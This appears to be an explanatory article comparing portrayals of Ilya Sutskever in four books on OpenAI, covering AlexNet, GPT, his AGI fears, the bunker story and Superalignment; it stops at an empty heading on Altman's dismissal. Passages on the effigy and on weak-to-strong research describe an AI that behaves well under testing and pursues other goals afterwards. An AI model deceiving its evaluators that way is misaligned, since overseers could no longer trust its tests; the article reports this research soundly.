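# Ilya Sutskever as portrayed in four books on OpenAI and deep learning

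## Sutskever's career and the four books that describe it

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who helped start the boom in deep learning as a student of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Deep learning uses large amounts of data to train large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until May 2024. In November 2023, he and three other members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within a week.

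Four journalists have told parts of this story in books: Cade Metz in *Genius Makers* (2021), Parmy Olson in *Supremacy* (2024), Karen Hao in *Empire of AI* (2025) and Keach Hagey in *The Optimist* (2025). Sutskever appears in all four books but isn't the main subject of any of them.

A few terms come up throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and building it safely is OpenAI's stated mission. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Scaling means improving neural networks mainly by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power.

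Authors who write about this period need Sutskever because he was present at many of its turning points. He worked in Hinton's laboratory when neural networks first clearly beat other methods at recognising images, at Google while the company was hiring the field's leading researchers, and at OpenAI from the start. Fortune (2023) attributed the end of Elon Musk's friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page largely to the contest over recruiting him. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists him with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as one of the three most cited living scientists in AI, and notes that all three signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An author can therefore use Sutskever's career to connect the research, the fear of its results and the boardroom.

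### Career

- 2012: In Toronto, Sutskever, his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky and Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose victory in a contest that year drew technology companies into the field.
- 2013: Google, having won an auction for the small company that the three had formed, took Sutskever into its research group Google Brain.
- December 2015: He left Google to help found OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, first as research director and later as chief scientist.
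- July 2023: OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike that was to work out how to control superintelligence.
- 17 November 2023: The board dismissed Altman on a video call. A week later he was running the company again, and most of the directors who had voted against him had lost their seats, as the publisher recounts in W. W. Norton's *The Optimist*.
- May 2024: Sutskever, who had apologised for his part in the dismissal, left OpenAI.
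- June 2024: He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former Apple executive, as Hetzner (2024) reported. By "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, and he did not have the moderation of offensive content in mind.

SSI took a large investment from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) gave SSI's valuation at the time as $32 billion. But by mid-November, SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's forecasting page *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

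### The four books

Metz, a technology correspondent at The New York Times who had earlier written for Wired, centered *Genius Makers* on Hinton. The book describes how a small group of academics held on to neural networks while most of their field dismissed the idea, and what happened once large companies began to bid for those academics. Penguin Random House's description of the book opens with Hinton, aged sixty-four and unable to sit down because of his back, and Demis Hassabis, the chess prodigy and neuroscientist who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. The two disagreed about how soon a machine could match the brain, and both ended up in the technology industry, amid what the publisher calls an arms race between Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

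The same description introduces OpenAI as a laboratory founded by Elon Musk and names neither Altman nor Sutskever. It is only marketing copy, but it suggests how little known both men were to general readers in 2021.

Metz's book came out in March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT and thirty-two before the dismissal. He therefore had no reason to search Sutskever's early career for signs of the later conflict, which makes his book a useful check on those whose authors knew about it. On its page for the book, the publisher mentions "hundreds of interviews" but doesn't name the people interviewed, so it is unclear whether Sutskever was one of them. The publisher also selected the praise on that page, from the biographer Walter Isaacson and the Los Angeles Times among others, so it is weak evidence of the book's accuracy.

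Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, follows Altman and Hassabis in parallel as the two protagonists of *Supremacy*. Each set out to build AGI for the good of humanity and tried to design an organisation that would keep it out of the hands of a single corporation, but Altman came to depend on Microsoft and Hassabis on Google. Olson argues that their rivalry gave control of the technology to the largest companies, whose interests then crowded out the founders' ideals. The book won the Financial Times and Schroders award for business book of the year in 2024.

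Sutskever appears in the OpenAI half of Olson's story, as the scientist whose work Altman's company depended on. The book came out in September 2024, less than a year after Altman's dismissal, so it lacks most of the detail that came out in 2025. It is unclear how many people Olson interviewed and whether Sutskever was among them.

In *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview published the week *Empire of AI* came out, Hao told Justin Hendrix (2025) that she had first planned a book about the whole industry but settled on OpenAI because she needed a central thread for the story. Hao, who trained as an engineer and has reported on AI since 2018, argues that each big AI company is an empire that takes data, land, water and cheap labour, mostly from people with little power to refuse, and justifies this by claiming to be morally better than its rivals. She said OpenAI presented itself as the good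 alternative to Google and DeepMind and decided that it had to stay ahead of them, which in practice meant ever larger models and data centres. In her view, this turned AI research into a race.

Hao's book is mainly about a system of power, and she did much of her reporting far from OpenAI's offices. She interviewed workers in Kenya who had read violent and sexual text for about $2 an hour so that OpenAI could build a content filter, and activists in Chile who were fighting a Google data centre over water. According to Hendrix, she conducted 300 interviews with around 260 people. About 90 were current or former OpenAI staff and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, so roughly half worked for none of these companies.

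NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025) noted that Altman was not among the people Hao interviewed. She did interview Sutskever, at OpenAI's office in August 2019, when she was preparing a profile of the company for MIT Technology Review. Hendrix also mentions her "interviews and interactions" with him and with Greg Brockman, another co-founder. It is unclear whether Sutskever also spoke to her about the events of 2023. Her introduction in Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* shows that she was already working on the book when the board dismissed Altman, so she could question people while their memories were fresh. But for Sutskever's state of mind that year, she relies on people she does not name. In a passage that Slashdot reproduced from an extract in The Atlantic, she cites "sources familiar with his thinking" for his loss of faith in Altman's leadership.

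Hao's view of AGI also affects how she portrays anyone who believes in it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she called the pursuit of AGI "quasi-religious" and argued that the concept has no fixed meaning because scientists do not agree on what intelligence is. In *Book Review*, a joint review of Hao and Hagey in the AI newsletter Transformer, the reviewer objected that most definitions of AGI do not depend on a theory of intelligence. OpenAI's own definition refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The reviewer seems right on this point, since one can observe whether a machine does a job without first settling what intelligence is. The objection does not refute Hao's claim that belief in AGI works like a faith inside OpenAI, because that claim concerns how people there talk and behave. But readers can expect her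 to notice whatever in Sutskever looks like religion, including the bunker he is said to have talked about.

Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman whose recurring theme is how little he has changed. According to Transformer's reviewer, Hagey shows senior managers at Loopt, Altman's first company, complaining to the board that he sometimes said untrue things, and a dozen of its leaders asking for a new chief executive. At Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman later ran, he hurt one of its founders by giving so much time to OpenAI. By the time Sutskever complains about Altman in 2023, the reader has met similar complaints twice. This pattern, which may well be a fair reading of Altman's life, casts Sutskever as the latest colleague to lose trust in him.

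The British publisher's page for *The Optimist* puts the number of interviews at "more than two hundred", while Regina Public Library's catalogue entry puts it at more than 250, including Altman's family, friends, teachers and mentors. Hagey also interviewed Altman himself. According to the Publishers Weekly review, he mostly equivocated when Hagey asked whether turning OpenAI into a for-profit company had brought on the arms race it once hoped to prevent. Before publication, Altman announced that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the books then forthcoming, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. That cooperation would not have given Hagey access to Sutskever, who had left the company a year earlier, and neither the publicity nor the reviews establish whether he talked to her.

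Reviewers have mostly thought Hagey's the better book and Hao's the better investigation. Kirkus Reviews gave Hagey's *The Optimist* a star and called her portrait "searching", and Publishers Weekly's reviewer thought she had set a high bar for later biographers. Transformer's reviewer found *The Optimist* tighter than Hao's book and better at linking Altman's youth to his later conduct, but too ready to give him the last word, above all on the agreements that restrained departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company. The same reviewer called Hao's reporting "exemplary" and her account the more damning of the two, but faulted her for one-sided economics and for brushing aside the risk of catastrophe. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, reviewed Hao's book for The New York Times and welcomed the breadth that Transformer's reviewer had found unfocused, calling the book "a corrective to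 tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley".

Hao's dismissal of catastrophic risk is probably the most serious of these faults for a reader interested in Sutskever, because that risk was a large part of what he said worried him.

### Sutskever as a secondary figure

Each author includes Sutskever where he matters to the main story. Metz mostly uses him as Hinton's gifted student, and Hagey uses him as a colleague who turns against Altman. What he did and thought in between matters less to either story, so a gap in one of the portraits is weak evidence that nothing happened during that time.

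Hao and Hagey both describe what Sutskever felt in 2023, and both rely heavily on anonymous accounts from colleagues and others close to the events. These sources may be well informed, but they had also taken sides in a bitter dispute or had careers that depended on its outcome. A reader who does not know their names cannot take that into account.

Transformer's reviewer wrote that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. But only a handful of people knew at first hand what passed between Sutskever and the directors before the dismissal, and Hao and Hagey may well have interviewed the same ones. If they did, their agreement shows that those witnesses told a consistent story to two careful reporters, which is some evidence for the story but weaker than two independent accounts would be.

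The books are more reliable on what Sutskever did in public and what he said directly to an author, as he did to Hao in 2019. They are weakest on his motives. On 1 October 2025, more than four months after the last of the four books came out, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The reasons others reported for his actions can now be compared with those he gave under oath, although a witness in a lawsuit also has interests to protect.

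## The scientist who bet on larger neural networks

Metz and Olson together cover most of Sutskever's rise. Metz describes his years in Hinton's laboratory and the company sale that took him to Google. Olson gives more detail on 2017 and 2018, when OpenAI used the transformer, a Google invention, to build the first GPT model.

### In Hinton's laboratory

In Metz's *Genius Makers*, Sutskever was an undergraduate when he walked into Hinton's office without an appointment. Hinton handed him a paper on backpropagation, the standard method for training a neural network, which traces an error in the network's answer back through its connections and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. Sutskever immediately began to criticise the paper. This account comes from PrometheusRoot's summary of the book, which wrongly includes Hinton's 2023 departure from Google among the events covered in the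 2021 book, so details that rest on the summary alone need some caution.

Sutskever's own version is less dramatic. In *This U of T alum is leading AI research at $1 billion*, an interview for the University of Toronto, he told Haikara that after his second year of mathematics he asked Diane Horton, an associate chair at the university, about machine learning research. She suggested that he speak to Hinton. Hinton gave him a few papers to read, and in 2003 the two began a project to improve an existing algorithm. Both versions can be true, since he may have gone to Hinton unannounced on Horton's advice, but the story of the surprise visit leaves Horton out and makes him look bolder.

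PrometheusRoot presents Sutskever's fellow student Alex Krizhevsky as his opposite. Krizhevsky was patient and spoke little. He had little interest in theory and thought of his work as pattern recognition and applied mathematics, hardly as AI. Sutskever was relentlessly intense. He did handstand push-ups in his apartment when an idea came together and declared that "success is guaranteed" before the results were in.

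Sutskever gave his reason for that confidence in O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. Human neurons are slow, yet people recognise things in a fraction of a second. If a neuron takes about ten milliseconds to pass on a signal, a person who recognises a face in a tenth of a second has used only about ten sequential steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each step. A network of 10 or 15 layers should therefore be able to do the same. He called this an old argument and said he had seen a version of it from the early 1980s.

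The argument shows that a good network of that depth probably exists, but not that anyone can train one. Sutskever told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in about 2010 or 2011 he changed his mind about whether anyone could, after James Martens, another Toronto researcher, had trained a ten-layer network with a new optimisation method. Krizhevsky had meanwhile written very fast code for training networks, and Sutskever began to work with him.

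The result was AlexNet, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters that each respond to one pattern, such as an edge, and combines those patterns into shapes and objects in its later layers. According to PrometheusRoot's retelling of Metz, Krizhevsky spent months training AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom. They entered it in a 2012 contest that used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The contest scored each program by its top-5 error, which Manning's *The AlexNet Moment* describes as how often the correct label is missing from the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

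The Toronto group cut the error rate by about two-fifths, in a field that had been improving by fractions of a percentage point. Backpropagation and convolutions were already decades old. The group mostly added scale, training with more labelled images and more computing power than academics had used before, which is why the result mattered so much to Sutskever's later thinking.

Most accounts give Krizhevsky the larger part in building the network, which bears his first name. Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough to dominate Silicon* says that he designed it, but that both students decided to enter the contest. Hinton told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh that Sutskever and Krizhevsky had developed it "with my help". Mal Warwick on Books, a review of Metz, gives Krizhevsky the leading role in computer vision.

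Sutskever's main contribution seems to have been his conviction that a large enough network would work. He described it after AlexNet had won, and may have remembered a hunch as a certainty. But he and Krizhevsky entered the contest with a method most researchers had given up on, so he probably believed in it at the time.

### The auction

Within days of the paper on AlexNet, the Chinese technology company Baidu offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years. Metz (2021) writes in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, an extract from his book, that Hinton asked Baidu whether he could seek other offers, and that Baidu agreed. Hinton then founded DNNresearch, a company with no products and no plans to make any, because he realised technology companies would pay far more for a start-up than for three new employees. He wasn't sure he wanted a company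 until his students talked him into it.

Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid by email in December 2012, while Hinton was at a conference at Lake Tahoe. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares, soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back and left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu continued to $44 million. Hinton then stopped the bidding for the night and decided to sell to Google without waiting for a higher bid.

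Google's engineers thought Hinton was joking. Metz explains that he cared more about finding the right home for his research than about the price, and that his students "saw the situation much as he did". Hinton received 40% of the money, according to Coinlive, a weak source for the figure. If that is right and the students split the rest equally, Sutskever made about $13 million before tax.

Metz reveals surprisingly little about Sutskever in this scene and doesn't name either student. The students watch the bids arrive on Hinton's laptop and debate which company they would rather join. Whenever Baidu's representative visits, they hide the mattress and wet towels that Hinton has set up to keep the air around his bed damp. Two senior Google engineers have dinner with the group that week, mainly to assess the students, whom they have never met.

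### From Google to OpenAI

Three years later, Sutskever left Google for a laboratory that had not yet been founded. According to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk recruited him personally. In his interview with Haikara, Sutskever traced the plan to a dinner in Menlo Park with Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others, and called leaving "an extremely difficult decision". His team at Google was doing very well, and staying carried no risk.

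The move probably cost him money too. In *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy*, Olson (2025) cites tax filings that put his 2016 pay at $1.9 million and writes that Google or Facebook would have paid him more. She also writes that some researchers joined OpenAI for the chance to work with people like him. That mattered because OpenAI spent about $30 million on salaries and computing in 2017, while DeepMind spent more than $440 million.

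When Haikara asked about OpenAI's research roughly five years after AlexNet, Sutskever named two main goals, neither of which was to build a chatbot. One was to combine machine learning with robotics, so that a robot could tidy a room or cook a meal in any house. The other was a system with general problem-solving ability that could learn to use almost any software, including hard computer games, as quickly as a person. He mentioned language mainly as a weakness of existing systems. He also said these systems could learn only from explicitly labelled examples, a limit that OpenAI's language models soon did much to remove.

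He already expected that researchers would one day match human intelligence, "quite possibly in our lifetimes". He also concluded that deep learning had improved quickly on every measure over the previous few years with rather few new fundamental ideas. That conclusion explains much of what he did next, because it suggested that a laboratory might make a lot of progress by scaling up its existing methods.

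### The transformer and the first GPT

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that the GPT models are built on. Google used it mainly to help computers understand text. In *Battle to Win the AI Race*, an English extract from her book, Olson writes that Sutskever "couldn't stop thinking about what the transformer could do with language" and wondered whether OpenAI could use it to generate text. He took the idea to Alec Radford, a young researcher and one of the few people at OpenAI working on language models.

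Radford had been stuck for at least six months. He had trained one model on two billion Reddit comments, and it had not worked well. At first he took the transformer as a crushing blow, proof that Google knew far more about AI than OpenAI did. But Google seemed to have no big plans for it, and he and Sutskever saw an opportunity.

The model behind Google Translate had two parts. To translate an English sentence into French, for example, an encoder read the whole sentence and turned it into lists of numbers that represented each word in its context. A decoder then wrote the translation one word at a time, using those numbers and the French words it had already produced. According to Olson, Radford and Sutskever decided to keep only the decoder. Its task was then to continue a text using only the words so far.

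Such a model learns to predict the next word. At each position in a passage, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's connections to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. Training lowers the sum of −log p(word t | words 1 to t−1) over all positions t. This sum is small when the model gives high probabilities to the words that occur. To write, the trained model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. A question followed by its answer is also text, so a model that continues text well can in principle answer questions.

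This design suited someone who believed in scaling, mainly because training data was plentiful. Training a translation model requires sentences that people have already translated, and training an image classifier requires labelled pictures. Next-word prediction requires only text, since the following word is always the right answer, and the internet holds a great deal of text. The transformer also processes all the words of a training passage at once, while earlier language networks processed them in order, so OpenAI could use many more chips to train it. Researchers could also make the model larger by stacking more layers of the same kind.

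Radford's team trained the first GPT on about seven thousand books, mostly self-published and many of them romances or vampire stories, and then tuned it for particular tasks with a smaller set of labelled examples. According to Olson, the team made more progress in two weeks with the transformer than in the previous two years. The team published its paper in June 2018. GPT-2, which followed in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that represent its connections), more than ten times as many as the first model, and produced more convincing text.

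In Olson's account of these months, a former employee recalls that Sutskever used to walk around the office asking colleagues whether they could make things bigger. She also describes him as sure of success if they did, in nearly the same words that PrometheusRoot quotes from Metz. Olson may have taken the phrase from Metz's earlier book, so the two books may not be independent sources for it.

Her own account shows that size was not enough. Radford's Reddit model had plenty of data and still failed, and larger data sets began to help only after Google's researchers published a design that could make good use of them. Sutskever was therefore partly betting that someone would keep finding such designs. He has since said something similar. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* reports his view in 2025 that the "age of scaling" was over and that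 progress would again depend on research. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he also calls the ability of language models to generalise "inadequate". He still thought scaling had worked very well for about five years, so he was not calling the earlier bet wrong.

### Who deserves the credit

The press has often called Sutskever "the brain behind ChatGPT". Olson's evidence supports part of this, because a chief scientist's job is largely to choose what a laboratory works on, and Sutskever chose well. He saw early that OpenAI could use the transformer to generate text, brought the idea to the right colleague and pressed for larger models when many researchers were still looking for cleverer algorithms.

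Radford was already working on language models when Sutskever came to him, and Radford ran the experiments. Olson credits them jointly with the idea of dropping the encoder. Google researchers had already published a decoder-only transformer in January 2018, some months before the first GPT paper. Eight people at Google had created the transformer itself.

OpenAI's own papers divide the credit in a similar way. Radford is the first author of the GPT and GPT-2 papers, and Sutskever is the last, a place that in machine learning usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the work. The GPT-3 paper, from 2020, lists 31 authors and credits Dario Amodei, who later co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic, with designing and leading the research. ChatGPT came out of that line of models two years later, so calling Sutskever the brain behind it leaves out at least Radford and Amodei.

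Sutskever's fame has also led people to overstate his role in other work. In his review, Mal Warwick calls Sutskever a co-inventor of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Sutskever contributed to it while at Google, but he was one of twenty authors on the paper.

The label is least accurate for ChatGPT as a product. Fortune described its launch as accidentally derailing Sutskever's plans for AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he created it. The books give good grounds for the narrower claim that he did more than almost anyone to set the direction of the research that made ChatGPT possible.

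## The believer in AGI who feared it

By the end of 2022, some of Sutskever's colleagues thought he was behaving like a religious leader. Most of what the public knows about this side of him comes from one reporter, Hao. In The Atlantic in November 2023, within days of Altman's dismissal, she and Charlie Warzel described him leading chants and burning an effigy. In May 2025, she added the story of a bunker in *Empire of AI* and in an extract in the same magazine. The two accounts are not independent, because the earlier article already drew on Hao's research for the book, as Willison (2023) noted in the blog post *20th November 2023*.

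### The chants and the effigy

Hao and Warzel talked to ten current and former OpenAI employees. Three who had worked with Sutskever said he had begun to act like a spiritual leader, according to the passage that Gravestein reprinted in an AI newsletter. His refrain was "feel the AGI", by which he meant that the company was about to reach its goal. He led employees in chanting it at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. Hao and Warzel don't say how many witnesses described the chant to them, but any of the party's many guests could have contradicted the story if it were false.

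At an offsite meeting of OpenAI's leaders in 2023, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy of an unaligned AI, which he had commissioned from a local artist, to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. The article cites two people "familiar with the event", who may not have been there, and doesn't name the location.

Hao's book is more specific than the 2023 article. In the book, the figure represents an AGI that OpenAI had believed to be aligned and then found to be deceitful, and Sutskever burns one at each of two retreats. In this version, he is also acting out a technical worry from alignment research. Developers judge an AI system mostly by how it behaves, so a system that could tell when they were testing it might behave well during the tests and pursue other goals afterwards.

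Olson finished *Supremacy* in March 2024, four months after the article, but her chapter on the dismissal mentions neither the chants nor the effigy. She sees something religious in OpenAI but connects it with Altman, who once wrote that the most successful founders create something like a religion. Metz's book came out before any of these events, so the details of both rituals depend largely on Hao's reporting. The slogan has better support, because Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, used it in public when he left OpenAI.

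### The bunker

In the summer of 2023, Sutskever met a group of new researchers and began to explain a plan for the time "once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. He replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, but that nobody would have to go in. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces an extract in which Hao attributes this exchange to one researcher who was present. Two other sources told her that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker.

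Between Sutskever's two replies, Hao explains that the bunker would protect the scientists who had built the technology, because governments around the world would want something so powerful. She does not quote him here, so the wording is hers, but it reads as a report of what he told the group.

The reason makes the plan less strange. A bunker might help against kidnappers, spies or a military raid, though it would be poor protection against a superintelligence, which could presumably find a way in or wait. The timing also fits, since Sutskever wanted the bunker ready before OpenAI released AGI, and the release would show other people what the company had. One can still doubt that a private company could hold out against a determined government or would be allowed to try.

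A few lines later, the researcher uses the word "rapture", which in some Christian traditions is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven. The researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that building AGI would bring about a rapture, and insisted that this was meant literally. This is a colleague's opinion, and Hao does not quote Sutskever using the word. The belief also fits badly with the bunker, because people who expect to be taken up to heaven have little need to hide from governments.

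Press retellings conflated Sutskever's point about governments with a researcher's line about a rapture. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, kept the point about governments, but their headline described a shelter for the day when machines became smarter than people, and they used the rapture line as a heading. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, left governments out. She put the rapture line under the heading "Rapturous" and wrote that Sutskever seemed to regard an apocalypse as a foregone conclusion, which is how his remark sounds without the reason he gave.

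Retellings also increased the number of witnesses. Al-Sibai wrote that two other people present had confirmed the exchange, but Hao's two additional sources confirmed only that Sutskever often talked about a bunker. Hetzner and Ivanova likewise attributed the remark to "people present at the time". Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever replied to their request for comment.

### Religion, ritual or political fear

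Hao thinks such episodes are part of a wider pattern. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she argued that "quasi-religious movements" had developed within Silicon Valley. She sets out the idea most fully in *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of *Empire of AI*. It describes two camps, the "Doomers", who want to slow AI down because it might destroy humanity, and the "Boomers", who want to build it as fast as possible. Hao argues that both preach "from the same bible". Each treats AGI as more or less inevitable, focuses on the distant future and claims the moral authority to keep AI under its own control.

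That chapter does not name Sutskever, but he suits its argument unusually well. In the extract on Slashdot, Hao writes that he seemed to people around him both boomer and doomer, more excited and more afraid than ever. Hao had good reason to include him, since he shows that one person can hold both attitudes. Her framing is also very strong, because other chapter titles, such as "Divine Right", "Ascension", "The Two Prophets" and "Deliverance", lead readers to expect a believer before they meet Sutskever.

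Gravestein goes further than Hao and calls the belief that AGI will arrive this decade or the next "entirely faith-based", because nobody knows whether such a system is possible. But an uncertain forecast isn't a matter of faith if the person making it has evidence and would change their mind. Sutskever had watched larger networks succeed for ten years. He may have concluded too much from those successes, but they were evidence, and he later revised his view of scaling.

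The rituals may also have been partly a joke. An anonymous commenter on the forum Lemmy, kromem, took the burning for a nod to Burning Man, a desert festival popular with San Francisco's technology workers that ends with the burning of a large wooden figure. The commenter compared the rituals to those of a sales team they had once worked near, which cheered and threw a foam football after every sale without anyone thinking it was a real sport. The comment isn't evidence of what Sutskever intended, but the comparison is sensible. His remark that the bunker would be optional also sounds like deadpan humour, though he seems to have brought up the bunker too often for it to have been only a passing joke.

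Former colleagues have mostly defended his seriousness without addressing the stories. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he urged OpenAI's staff to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their work required. He used the slogan as a call to responsibility, which suggests that at least some of those who chanted it understood it that way. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that Sutskever thought hard about safety and the effects of AI on society. He also described a silly, playful side that the public rarely saw. Altman had reasons to be generous so soon after the dismissal, but he had also known Sutskever for more than eight years.

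The bunker is easiest to explain as fear of a political crisis, and that fear predated 2023. In September 2017, when Musk was seeking control of OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to him and Altman that the company's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". In the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, he warned that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Someone long worried about who would control AGI could well conclude that governments would try to seize it. Manning's chapter on him treats the rituals and his warnings about superintelligence together, as signs of a move from optimism to "urgent caution". This seems closer to the evidence than the rapture explanation, although the 2017 email shows that some of the caution was there much earlier.

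None of this refutes Hao, but her reading describes OpenAI's culture better than it explains why Sutskever was afraid. People can express a reasonable fear in ways that make a workplace feel like a congregation, and at least three of his colleagues experienced OpenAI that way.

### Openness and machine consciousness

Sutskever's first recorded worry about safety concerned how open OpenAI should be. In January 2016, weeks after the company's launch, he wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI. He was replying to an article about a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He reasoned that if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one first. He took the "Open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone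 should benefit from AI, and thought the company did not have to share the science behind it. For the time being he favoured sharing, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in March 2024, in answer to Musk's lawsuit.

In March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without details of its size or training data, Sutskever was blunter, telling The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its work so freely.

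Olson finds OpenAI's argument for secrecy hard to believe. In 2019 the company decided it could release the full GPT-2 because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and she asks why it didn't also publish the training details. She thinks Altman probably wanted to protect OpenAI from competitors and from lawsuits over copyrighted material. She adds that secrecy could make the long-term danger worse, because outside researchers can't learn to control systems they aren't allowed to study.

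Her suspicion of the company is reasonable, but it does not refute Sutskever's view. He had made the argument in a private email almost seven years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no product to protect. Less flatteringly, the email also shows that he regarded OpenAI's openness, which had helped to attract idealistic researchers, as temporary from the start.

His best-known remark about machine minds is from February 2022, when he wrote on Twitter that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, flatly disagreed. Altman publicly defended Sutskever, pointing to the word "may". Some later accounts dropped that word, including Al-Sibai's, which says Sutskever claims to believe that some models are slightly conscious. He offered no test or argument with the remark, so it is weak evidence about the models, but it is fairly good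 evidence of how seriously he took them nine months before ChatGPT was released.

### Superalignment

Sutskever had spent most of his time making AI more capable, but by the summer of 2023 he was spending half of it on safety, Hao writes in the extract on Slashdot. She names Hinton as one of two sources for his belief that AGI was now imminent, which makes this one of the few claims about his state of mind that readers can trace to a person. Sutskever thought even superintelligence could arrive within ten years, according to Fortune.

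OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling a superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't cover computing power secured later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

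The team started from a weakness in how OpenAI trained its models. People compared a model's answers, and training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may not be able to judge the work of a system far more capable than they are. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it at very large scale to work on aligning more capable systems. They would have to check that system first. As one check, they planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether their methods could detect them, which is close to the situation the effigy represented.

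In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with Sutskever among its authors. Nobody could yet test how people would supervise a superintelligence, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superintelligence. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. Then they measured how much of the gap between the two models the large one had closed:

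(accuracy of the large model trained on the weak labels − accuracy of the small model) ÷ (accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels − accuracy of the small model)

A result of 0 means that the large model only learned to imitate its weak teacher, including its mistakes, while 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. The large models usually did better than their teachers. With a training method that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the teacher's labels, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, even though its teacher was only at the level of GPT-2. The same approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products. The experiments also left open whether a model trying to deceive its supervisor would respond the same way.

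The team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it, as Fortune's *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) recounts. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year project, and OpenAI broke up the team.

The books seem to cover little of this research. Olson writes that Sutskever's fears came to resemble those of Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, and that he particularly disliked the GPT Store, where developers could make money from their own versions of ChatGPT. She does not explain what he thought might go wrong inside a powerful model or how he hoped to prevent it. She had little reason to, because she regards talk of extinction largely as a distraction from present harms such as biased software.

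Both Olson and Hao, in *Gods and Demons*, trace the fear of AI catastrophe to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its adherents multiply the chance of an event by how good or bad it would be, so even a tiny chance of human extinction can outweigh a present evil such as poverty. Both are wary of this reasoning, but Sutskever does not seem to have relied on it. He expected superintelligence soon and thought nobody yet knew how to control it, and neither belief depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

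Hagey approaches safety through Altman's conduct. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an extract from her book, presents safety mainly as a question of whether Altman had told the truth about safety approvals. That suits a biography of Altman, but it tells the reader little about what Sutskever feared from the technology. The effigy Hao describes, which represents an AGI that only seems aligned, comes closest to one of his technical ideas, although she uses it mainly to show his fervour.

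## The dismissal of Sam Altman

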